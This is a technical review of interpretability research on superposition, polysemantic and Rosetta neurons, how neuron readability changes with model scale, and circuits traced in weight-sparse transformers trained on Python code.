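A language model's loss falls predictably as the model grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition helps explain this pattern. They trained a similar toy network on features of unequal frequency and controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

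With weak superposition, the network stored only the most frequent features, and its loss came from the features it left out. How fast the loss fell with width depended on how the feature frequencies were distributed. When superposition was strong, the network stored all the features, and the loss came from overlaps between their directions. With many more directions than dimensions, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width halves the loss. This scaling held for a wide range of frequency distributions.

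Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that converts the final residual stream into predictions. These models fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91. The exponent calculated for the Chinchilla models, a series trained to study scaling, is 0.88.

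If that is right, wider models improve partly because the overlaps between features shrink, although they don't disappear. The typical overlap is about 0.03 at a width of 1,000 and about 0.01 at 10,000. Among toy networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss, and Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition in language models. Following that advice might well make the neurons harder to read. The evidence is indirect because it concerns tokens and the residual stream instead of features and MLP neurons. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge another theory that predicts the same loss proportional to 1/m, though mainly for networks with more parameters than they need.

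### Broader, wider and deeper networks

The theory most clearly predicts trouble for interpretability when the training text covers more subjects. Adding chemistry papers to the story model's training text would make loud noises a smaller part of it. The papers would also add features that seldom appear in the same passage as loud noises, so these features would rarely interfere with the loud-noise feature if they shared its neuron. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on features that never occurred together, the networks represented those features as opposite directions in the same dimension. A second meaning for the loud-noise neuron would therefore more likely come from chemistry than from another sound. Elhage and colleagues also point out that language models know about people with only a modest public profile, whose names must make up less than one in a million tokens.

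Widening a network helps keep neurons to one meaning only if its width grows faster than the number of useful features. In a toy network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that when the number of features was fixed, networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones, and that in the largest networks the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had levelled off.

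There may be no obvious width at which a language model has learned every useful feature. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the words ranked 1,001 to 10,000 make up about as much text as those ranked 101 to 1,000. If features follow the same pattern, the next tenfold increase in stored features is worth about as much as the last one. Elhage and colleagues left open whether enough scale would eventually remove superposition, but they expected less of it in mixtures of experts, which can add neurons without a matching increase in computation.

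The driving network is at the opposite extreme. Superposition requires a network to represent more features than it has neurons, and those features must rarely be present. This network meets neither condition, because its one task is narrow and curvature has some value in every frame.

The theory explains the effects of depth least well, because the basic toy network has a single bottleneck. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that describing one set of activations doesn't characterise how a whole deep model responds to its input. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a larger proportion of neurons are polysemantic in later layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears, which are rarer than edges. In language models, however, they found that neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic,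 perhaps because that layer has to separate uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German. Extra layers also write to the same residual stream, so a model that gets deeper but not wider must fit more features into the same number of dimensions. This could matter at the frontier, since Liu and colleagues observe that models beyond 70 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth.

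### Sharing by accident

A neuron can have several meanings even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features lie along the diagonals between the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features' directions are at right angles. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* says that researchers often conflate polysemanticity, where one neuron has several meanings, with superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that a neuron that seems to represent two unrelated concepts may be responding to one word with two senses, such as "bank".

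*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) proposes that much of the sharing of neurons between features results from the network's random initial weights. The paper's toy network has at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have its own neuron. A penalty on activity pushes each feature towards a single neuron, usually the one that matched it best at the start. If the same neuron is the best match for two features, it may end up representing both.

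With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting with the same best match. In half of these cases they have opposite signs, so the neuron can go up for one and down for the other, and the ReLU on the output removes the interference. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of neurons shared by accident is about n²/4m. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a longer account of the same work, reports that experiments with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons matched this formula, which gives 64 shared neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. Eliminating shared neurons entirely would take roughly n² neurons.

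The set-up is rather artificial. It lets a neuron use opposite signs to distinguish two features, which an ordinary ReLU neuron can't do because its output is never negative. Each training example also contains only one feature, so two features that share a neuron are never active at once. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test the prediction.

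### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations differ most clearly when a network gets wider and the number of features stays the same. If sharing is accidental, the proportion of shared neurons is about n²/4m² for n features and m neurons, so doubling the width cuts it to a quarter. If superposition is the cause, sharing persists until the network has room for all the features worth storing. The predictions are harder to separate for language models, because a wider model probably learns more features as well. If n and m both double, the accidental proportion doesn't change, and in the simplest superposition model neither does the number of features per dimension. Counting polysemantic neurons in larger and larger dense models therefore isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that showing superposition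 requires recovering more features than there are dimensions, which a list of neuron labels can't do.

A better test is how much capability a model loses when its neurons' meanings are separated. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a shared neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and training briefly, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature. If most sharing is accidental, adjustments like this might make a large model more readable with little or no loss of capability. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* offers some support, though only from a simple task of decoding features. Starting the neurons with negative biases made many more of them monosemantic without increasing the loss, even when there were fewer neurons than features. Elhage and colleagues expect real language models to lose a lot of performance, since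 a model with superposition probably performs as well as a monosemantic one with several times as many neurons.

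## Do single neurons become easier or harder to read as dense models grow?

Both seem to happen as dense models grow. They gain neurons that respond cleanly to one thing, but they gain other neurons much faster, and those may be getting slightly harder to read. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found this split in language and vision models with about 80 million to 30 billion parameters. Earlier studies reported that readability fell with size, stayed level or depended on the feature. Much of that disagreement comes from how researchers chose which neurons to examine.

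### Finding the same neuron in two models

The largest models in the study have about two million neurons, too many for people to inspect, so Dravid and colleagues needed an automatic way to pick out promising ones. They searched for what they call Rosetta neurons, which respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. Two models are unlikely to mix the same unrelated features by chance, so a neuron that appears in both probably reflects something in the data.

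For language, they paired models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and ran both on the same text, about 10 million tokens long. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the team compared activations over the stretches of text between token boundaries that both models share. They then correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other and kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match, so some neurons could go unpaired. For vision, they paired image generators with image-recognition models and compared them on 50,000 generated images.

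The number of Rosetta neurons, R, followed a power law:

R = c N^α,

where N is the total number of neurons, c is a constant that depends on the models, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a factor of 50. Since 50^0.5 is about 7 and 50^0.7 is about 15, the largest models have 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons as the smallest. Their share of all neurons falls to between 14 and 31 per cent of what it was. If one neuron in ten had a partner in the smallest model, only about one in 70 to one in 32 would have a partner in the largest.

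These curves fit the counts very closely, but each uses only three to six model sizes. The finding that the number of Rosetta neurons grows more slowly than the network is therefore more reliable than the exact exponents.

A larger model also offers more candidates for a match, so the count might rise by chance. To check, Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks and found few matches and no consistent increase with size. They also shuffled the inputs in trained models, which kept each neuron's activations the same but broke their alignment with the other model's. Only 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no trend. Accepting looser matches, such as neurons among each other's several best, raised the counts, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1.

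The number of Rosetta neurons did not rise steadily with size in the DINOv3 family of image models, although it did in its predecessor, DINOv2, and in the other families. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that keeps its internal representations similar to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how neurons come to represent features. If so, growth in the number of Rosetta neurons depends on the training method as well as on model size.

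### Why the shared fraction shrinks

To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues extend the idea of limited capacity that Scherlis and colleagues had used. They rank features from most to least important and assume that importance falls as a power of rank:

w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1.

If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. Each feature also has an isolation score, s_r. To calculate it, take the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly and divide the variation due to that feature by the variation due to everything else. A neuron that owes four-fifths of its variation to one feature gives that feature a score of 4. Training then acts as though it were solving this problem:

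maximise Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN.

The logarithm gives diminishing returns. Raising a score from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to log(1 + s), while raising it from 9 to 10 adds about 0.10. The budget on the right grows in proportion to N because the total variation across N neurons does too, and κ is a constant.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. This means that w_r / (1 + s_r) equals the same number for all of them, which gives

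s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and zero for the rest.

Here r₀ is the rank beyond which features are no longer isolated. The scores sum to a budget roughly proportional to r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). A feature produces a Rosetta neuron if its score passes a fixed threshold τ, which is true of features up to rank r₀ / (1 + τ)^(1/β). The number of Rosetta neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than N.

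With β = 2, κ = 1 and τ = 3, a network of 10,000 neurons has an r₀ of 101, and about 50 features pass the threshold. In a network of a million neurons, r₀ is 1,001 and about 500 features pass. The larger network has a hundred times as many neurons but only ten times as many clean ones, so their share drops from 0.5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The tenth feature was already clean in the smaller network, and its score rises from about 100 to about 10,000. The 200th feature had no isolation in the smaller network and scores 24 in the larger one.

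The exponents measured in real models correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. But nobody has measured β independently, and any value above 1 produces slower-than-proportional growth, so the close fit is only modest support for the model. The model also assumes that networks always have more features to represent than neurons. If useful features ran out, r₀ would eventually pass the last one, and every feature would get its own clean neuron. The model therefore describes what happens if superposition persists at every size, and the toy networks left open whether it does.

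### The gap between shared neurons and the rest

The same model also predicts that Rosetta neurons become cleaner as a network grows, while the remaining neurons become more crowded. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect and tested it separately in language and vision models.

In the language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with the direction representing each vocabulary token. A neuron that strongly promotes a few tokens and has little effect on the others has high kurtosis, a measure that Scherlis and colleagues applied to features. The average kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen-2.5. For other neurons it stayed near zero, and in Pythia it fell.

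For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with heat maps of where it was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As the vision models grew, GPT-5.4 judged a larger proportion of Rosetta neurons monosemantic and a smaller proportion of the others. They tested GPT-5.4 by having it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. When it was given more images for each neuron, it called fewer neurons monosemantic, but the gap between the two groups hardly changed.

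Some of the rise in selectivity among Rosetta neurons could come from how they are chosen. They make up a smaller share of a larger model, so if the matching procedure favours selective neurons, the ones it keeps will be more selective. But this effect alone would also leave more of the fairly selective neurons among the rest and raise their average selectivity. That average fell in Pythia and in the vision models, so something else must be happening too.

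In larger Pythia models, the Rosetta neurons' strongest activations also came more often from code and mathematics, and less often from ordinary prose and conversation. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger ones had not seen more code. Randomly chosen non-Rosetta neurons showed no such shift. This fits the allocation model, in which extra neurons let a network isolate features further down the ranking. It also suggests that broad training data doesn't stop specialised features from getting their own neurons.

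### A neuron for JavaScript

One neuron in Pythia-6.9B shows how selective a Rosetta neuron can be. Dravid and colleagues had a language model label neurons from their strongest activations on general text, then chose the most active Rosetta neuron labelled as JavaScript. They ranked a collection of functions in six programming languages by the neuron's average activation, and took functions from the top until they had as much text as all the JavaScript in the collection.

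The selection matched the real JavaScript with an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.06 for a random selection. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The two were almost equal here, so about 98 per cent of the selected text was JavaScript. The team then trained GPT-2 further on the selected functions and tested it on new JavaScript. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 3.02, almost as low as the 3.01 it reached when trained on the correctly labelled data.

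They chose a second neuron by the same rule from the non-Rosetta neurons in the same layer. It also had a JavaScript label, but its F1 was only 0.09, and many of the functions that activated it most were in PHP. The two neurons had much the same description but behaved very differently, which again shows the problem with labels based on the strongest activations.

The test shows that the neuron distinguishes JavaScript from five other languages. But the collection contains no prose, mathematics or web pages, so the neuron could also respond to something else in the rest of the training text. Dravid and colleagues present the result as a case study of one neuron, so we can't infer much from it about how many others would do as well.

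### What matching leaves out

Two models can share a neuron that people can't read. Both could have learned the same odd combination of features, or a consistent feature that has no name in English. The matching rule also sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match without being very alike.

A readable neuron can also have no match in another model. Suppose one model has a single neuron for all text in capital letters, while another has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. The first model's neuron can pair with at most one of these, which leaves at least two readable neurons outside the Rosetta group. The falling share of Rosetta neurons therefore does not directly measure the share of readable neurons.

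Dravid and colleagues warn that their selectivity measures are proxies, useful for comparing groups of neurons but not for deciding whether a particular neuron has one meaning. The number of meanings also depends on how broadly categories are defined. In their example, a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if it is species. The kurtosis measure is also based only on which tokens a neuron promotes. A neuron that detected French text, and so slightly promoted thousands of French words, might be easy to describe but score poorly.

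Matching also says nothing about how neurons work together, which other researchers have studied by tracing neuron-level circuits in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Scores for the average neuron

The earlier studies with the most negative results tried to measure readability across a whole network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested people on 767 units from nine image models, choosing the units at random within each model. In the convolutional models, a unit was one filter's output across the whole image. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.

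Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then predicted which of two new images would activate it more. About 30 people judged each unit. For most models, participants were right around 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Neither more parameters nor training on 400 million images instead of about a million meaningfully improved their accuracy. Participants did worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

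The 80 per cent score comes from an easy test, because the two new images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, at the 99th percentile of activation, the scores dropped sharply. Participants understood what activates a unit most strongly much better than they understood the rest of its behaviour.

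Human testing was too expensive to extend far, so in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar images are. Its scores for individual units correlated with the human scores at 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 image models and found that more accurate models tended to have less readable units. Wider layers, however, tended to have more readable units, as we would expect from superposition if width gives features more room. But wider layers often differ in other ways, such as depth, so this only suggests that width helps.

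Results for language models were similar. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored the descriptions by the procedure set out earlier. Slightly over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. In *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on this work, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10 and add that scores "plummet" as the model being described gets larger.

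Scores are lower in later layers, which OpenAI suggests may be one reason the method works poorly on larger models. Scores also depend on who writes the descriptions. More capable models wrote better ones, and people did better than GPT-4, so a low score can mean either that a neuron is complicated or that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern.

Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for easily described directions, each a weighted combination of neurons. These directions averaged 0.718, which Atkinson and Feucht compare with 0.147 for single neurons. The difference suggests that the layer contained describable features that did not line up with individual neurons.

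High scores weren't entirely reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audited the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident and found high error rates and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described. Repeating the original measurement on newer models would be affordable. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimates that automatically describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 costs about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods, and describing neurons involves much the same work.

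### Starting from a feature

Researchers can choose a feature and look for the neurons that represent it, instead of choosing a neuron and asking what it means. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included programming languages, parts of speech and the occupations of famous people.

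Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons. They reduced k from 256 to 1 and measured how accuracy changed. If one neuron does almost as well as 256, the feature has something close to a dedicated neuron. If accuracy drops sharply, either the model spreads the feature over many neurons or the feature is a combination of several others.

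On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but this varied by feature. Some facts about people, and some kinds of context such as the programming language, got a dedicated neuron only once the model was large enough. Parts of speech and compound words looked much the same at every size. A few of the simplest features, such as capitalisation, were more concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models split such features into finer ones, as in the capital-letters example above. A classifier for the old, coarse feature then needs several neurons, even if each is easier to understand than the single neuron they replaced.

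Superposition remained despite the smaller number of neurons per feature. In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that each respond to a large number of unrelated phrases. Three of them respond to "social security", but also to so much else that none can identify the phrase on its own. Adding their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the test. Statistics of the weights suggest that the first quarter of the layers has much more superposition than the rest.

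A neuron can detect one feature almost perfectly on test data and still respond mostly to other things. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but in the full text titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the test data to reveal the problem. Gurnee and colleagues say that, for the same reason, it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning.

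Their ablations raise a different problem for larger models. A neuron that detects French can be just as readable in a large model as in a small one, yet explain far less of what the model does with French. They set a French neuron to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting French text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the loss rose by 8 per cent. In the largest, with about 524,000, it rose by only 0.2 per cent, probably because other neurons carry much of the same information.

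A neuron's effect can even reverse as models grow. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes neurons associated with the agent of a sentence (the person or thing performing the action) in four models with between 0.4 million and 57 million parameters. Removing these neurons hurt the smaller models but improved the larger ones. Neurons associated with time mattered at every size. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result is a reason not to assume that a neuron in a small model does the same job as its counterpart in a larger one.

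### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate the number of readable neurons from their share. In an invented example, a small model has 40,000 neurons, of which 10 per cent are Rosetta neurons. People can read 80 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the others, or 35 per cent overall. A large model has 2 million neurons, of which 2 per cent are Rosetta neurons, consistent with their number growing as about the 0.6 power of the total neuron count. People can read 90 per cent of those and 25 per cent of the others. The overall share falls to 26 per cent, although the number of readable Rosetta neurons rises from 3,200 to 36,000.

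A study that samples neurons at random from these two models will correctly report that readability fell. If it examines 84 neurons from each, as Zimmermann and colleagues did in 2023, it will find about eight Rosetta neurons in the first sample and about two in the second. A study that starts with a feature and looks for the best neuron, as Gurnee and colleagues did, will often find one of the clean ones and report an improvement, which is also correct.

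The vision studies also cover size ranges that barely overlap. The largest model that people tested in 2023 had 89 million parameters, and the smallest vision models in the Rosetta comparison have about 80 million. Finding no trend below 89 million therefore doesn't contradict a trend above it. The tests differ in difficulty too, because a short English description has to predict a neuron's activity across ordinary text, while the participants only had to compare two extreme images.

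The relationship between size and readability may also differ between vision and language models. The forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* discusses a proposal that networks become harder to read as they grow more capable, then easier again once they learn crisper concepts. In the post, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the sparse-probing study, rejects this as a general rule. He says that tiny image models had proved very hard to interpret, but tiny transformers were fairly easy.

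None of these measurements covers a frontier model. Kimi K3 has about 254 million neurons, 127 times as many as the largest language models in the Rosetta comparison. If the same exponents held at that size, it would have 11 to 30 times as many Rosetta neurons as those models, but their share of the network would be only 9 to 23 per cent as large. That is a long extrapolation from a few families of dense models, and a mixture of experts might behave differently.

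## Can a language model with very few connections be read circuit by circuit?

A language model with very few connections can be read circuit by circuit for a few simple behaviours. Gao and colleagues traced how a model trained on Python code chooses the quotation mark that closes a string, and their explanation needs only nine connections. They limited the number of connections during training, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons, whereas studies of dense models work with whatever neurons ordinary training produces. The resulting circuits are much smaller than those in comparable dense models, but the more complicated ones are still hard to follow.

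### Training under a limit

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token, in a design close to GPT-2's. The training data was 35 billion tokens of Python written by two OpenAI models. About 10 billion of these were deliberately simple and repetitive, in the hope that interesting circuits would show up even in a small model. The rest were closer to ordinary code.

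The training procedure cuts each matrix back to its largest weights by absolute value, keeping the same share in every matrix. If the limit were two, a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and −0.1 would keep only 0.9 and −0.7. The procedure sets the other weights to zero but still calculates updates for them at the next step, and a large enough update lets a zeroed weight replace one that was kept.

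All the weights can be nonzero at first, but the permitted fraction falls steadily over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. This limit also covers biases and the matrices that convert tokens into the residual stream and the residual stream into predictions. To stop neurons from going permanently inactive, the procedure avoids leaving any neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights.

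One component stays dense, a table with a score for every pair of tokens, which the model uses to estimate what usually follows the latest token. People can read this table directly, and without it the sparse weights would have to store common pairs.

Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity also helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size. Sparser weights also made activity in the residual stream more concentrated, even without a rule requiring it, so the two kinds of sparsity are partly linked.

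### Finding the smallest circuit

In one of the 20 two-choice tasks, the model must predict "in" after the start of a "for" loop and a colon after the start of a "while" loop. In another, it must decide from a file's name whether the program should open the file for reading or writing. The string-closing prompts come in pairs that differ only in the opening quotation mark, so a model can't do well by always preferring one answer.

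Gao and colleagues search for circuits among very small parts, which they call nodes. A node can be a neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads or writes one number of the residual stream. They call each of the stream's 2,048 positions a residual channel.

Every node gets a mask value between −1 and 1. Nodes with positive values stay, and the search freezes the others at their average activation over the training data. It then adjusts the mask values to minimise

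task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Ordinary training methods can't handle this directly, because a small change in a mask value usually leaves the node in or out as before, and the loss doesn't move. The search therefore treats the abrupt switch as a smooth S-shaped curve when it calculates which way to adjust each value. Once the mask is trained, a final step finds the number of nodes that just reaches the target loss of 0.15.

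The pruned model keeps the same nodes for every prompt and token. Gao and colleagues emphasized this when they announced the work, because such a circuit describes how the model does a task, while some other methods produce a separate circuit for each input. The results depend heavily on the search settings, so they retuned those settings for every combination of model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time. The pruned model's outputs are often badly calibrated, so they also rescaled and shifted them, though they say they are unsure whether this is principled in general.

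### A sixteenfold difference

For the main comparison, the team found the smallest circuit for each task in a sparse model and a dense model with similar pretraining loss. They averaged the number of edges with a geometric mean so that one huge circuit wouldn't dominate. (For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the arithmetic mean is 505.) The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, and the ratio stayed roughly the same when the team set a higher or lower target for task loss.

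Some of this gap may come from how Gao and colleagues count edges. Their search removes nodes, not individual edges, so every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes adds to the total. In a dense model, a circuit with 20 channels feeding 10 neurons has about 200 edges, even if most have a negligible effect. Also removing weak edges might shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones. They agree that pruning edges directly would be better.

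They also ran the test in reverse, freezing the circuit's nodes at their average values and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, even though the circuits are only a tiny fraction of the network, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. A dense model with many redundant pathways might well keep performing after such a change, as the large Pythia model did when its French neuron was disabled.

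Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) mostly reproduces the size difference on three tasks in English but argues that the pruning can produce circuits that work differently from the full model.

### How the model closes a string

Gao and colleagues chose tasks that looked simple and read three circuits by hand. In the simplest task, the prompt contains a string that opens right after a bracket, as in `print("`, and the model has to close the string with the same kind of quotation mark.

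The circuit relies on an attention head, which calculates how much information to take from each token so far. The current token supplies a number called a query, and every token supplies a key and a value. The head gives token j the weight

wⱼ = e^(q kⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(q kᵢ),

where q is the query and kⱼ is the key, and adds up the values in proportion to these weights. Real heads use several channels for each (16 in most of these models), but only one query, one key and one value matter here.

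OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, explains that the model starts by representing single and double opening quotes in separate residual channels. In the first MLP layer, neuron 2790 reads the single-quote channel and neuron 863 reads the double-quote channel.

Both neurons then write to two more channels. Channel 985 becomes positive after either kind of quotation mark, so it shows that a string has opened. Channel 460 becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type. Gao and colleagues call these two channels neurons in their text, but their diagram shows them as parts of the residual stream.

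The information stays at the opening mark until layer 10, where an attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. The query at the end of the string is a positive constant. Suppose the query is 4, and the key is 2 on the opening mark and 0 on the other 49 tokens. The opening mark then gets an attention weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 49), or about 98 per cent, so the head copies the value stored there almost exactly. It writes the result to channel 83, whose sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

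Of the nine edges, two lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, one joins channel 985 to the key, one joins channel 460 to the value, and one joins the value to channel 83. The 12 nodes are the two neurons, the query, the key, the value, and seven points where a block reads from or writes to the stream.

Treating the query as a constant is a simplification, so the team tested it on all kinds of code. Fixing the query at one value raised the pretraining loss by 0.000026, while disabling it raised the loss by 0.000147. The query's variation therefore matters a little for some of the data, but most of its contribution comes from its constant part.

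### Counting brackets and predicting mistakes

The second task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit again starts with a detector. Every opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a head in layer 2 sums these channels into a single value that is high on opening brackets.

That head's query is close to zero, so every token gets the same weight and the head averages the detector over the text so far. It writes the average to channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues label "nesting depth". A head in layer 4 then turns this graded signal into a yes-or-no output. It has an attention sink, a learned constant that draws attention away from the tokens. For example, with one token and a sink of 6, a score of 3 gives the token about 5 per cent of the attention, and a score of 9 gives it about 95 per cent. In the model, only nested lists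 produce a score well above the sink, so only they trigger the double closing bracket.

The label "nesting depth" overstates what the circuit measures, which is how common opening brackets are in the preceding text. If the detector outputs 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2. If the list grows to 50 tokens with no new opening brackets, the average falls to 0.04, below the 0.1 for a short flat list with one in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and its mistakes closely tracked the falling activity of channel 1249.

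They also predicted the opposite mistake. A stray opening bracket in a comment above a flat list raises the average, and the model did close the list with two brackets.

These predictions support the explanation better than the circuit's small size does. The long-list test used the full model, not the pruned one, on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar capability, so the weakness isn't unique to sparse training. Dense models may still count brackets differently, since a different mechanism could fail on the same lists.

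Gao and colleagues' explanation is simpler than the network. They removed a head in layer 3 that appears to amplify the depth signal from layer 2, and strengthened the layer 2 signal to compensate. To check this simplification, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a simple multiple of layer 2's, plus a constant. This raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they zeroed the contribution, so layer 3 adds little of its own here. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

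### Following a variable's type

In the third task, a variable called `current` starts as either an empty set or an empty string. When the variable appears again several lines later, the model has to predict `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

The model needs two attention steps to find the type of `current`. In `current = set()`, the name comes before the type, and tokens receive information only from earlier tokens. The first `current` therefore can't carry the type, so matching the later `current` to it would not be enough. A head in layer 4 first copies the name forward onto the token for the set or string. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 finds the token that now carries that name and copies the type from it.

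Gao and colleagues are less sure of this account. They "believe" the model works this way, based on inspecting the circuit, which they describe as only partly disentangled. The account explains the route the information takes but doesn't give every channel a clear meaning. The task also uses the same variable name every time, which makes it easier than following variables in general. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* provides the weights of the model used for the bracket and variable circuits, so other researchers can examine both.

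### Starting from the network instead of a task

A researcher who didn't know what to look for would have to pick a node and follow its edges. The difficulty depends partly on how many edges the node has, including those unrelated to the behaviour being studied. The two neurons and the attention channels in the string circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. A person could check all 41, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit without the task.

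The bracket circuit is much harder to read. Its six channels have 283 edges, but the simplified explanation uses four. The attention channels and MLP neurons that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217 edges. A reader who didn't know the task would have no way to pick out the four edges that matter, and Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to make progress.

The seven channels that track a variable's type have 100 edges, or about 14 per channel, not far above the roughly 10 per component in the string circuit. The team thinks that this circuit too may be hard to read without the task. The number of connections therefore can't be the only obstacle. It also matters whether each channel has a clear meaning once someone has followed its connections.

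*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested how far reading without a task can go by examining single MLP weights on general text. The method zeroes a weight and finds the places where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes short Python functions meant to pick out those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a function, the method restores the weight only where the function returns true and calculates

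recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_z − L₀).

Here L₀ is the model's normal loss, L_z is the loss with the weight zeroed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only at the chosen places. If these are 2.340, 2.344 and 2.341, the recovery is 0.75, the lowest passing value. Restoring the weight everywhere except the chosen places must also recover no more than 0.25. A function that picks out more than half of all tokens fails automatically.

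On this test, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models had a description that held up reliably on new text, compared with 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70M, a small dense model. Pythia was trained on a much broader mixture of text, which may explain part of that gap. In a fairer comparison between two models with the same architecture and the same training stories, the figure was 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the dense one.

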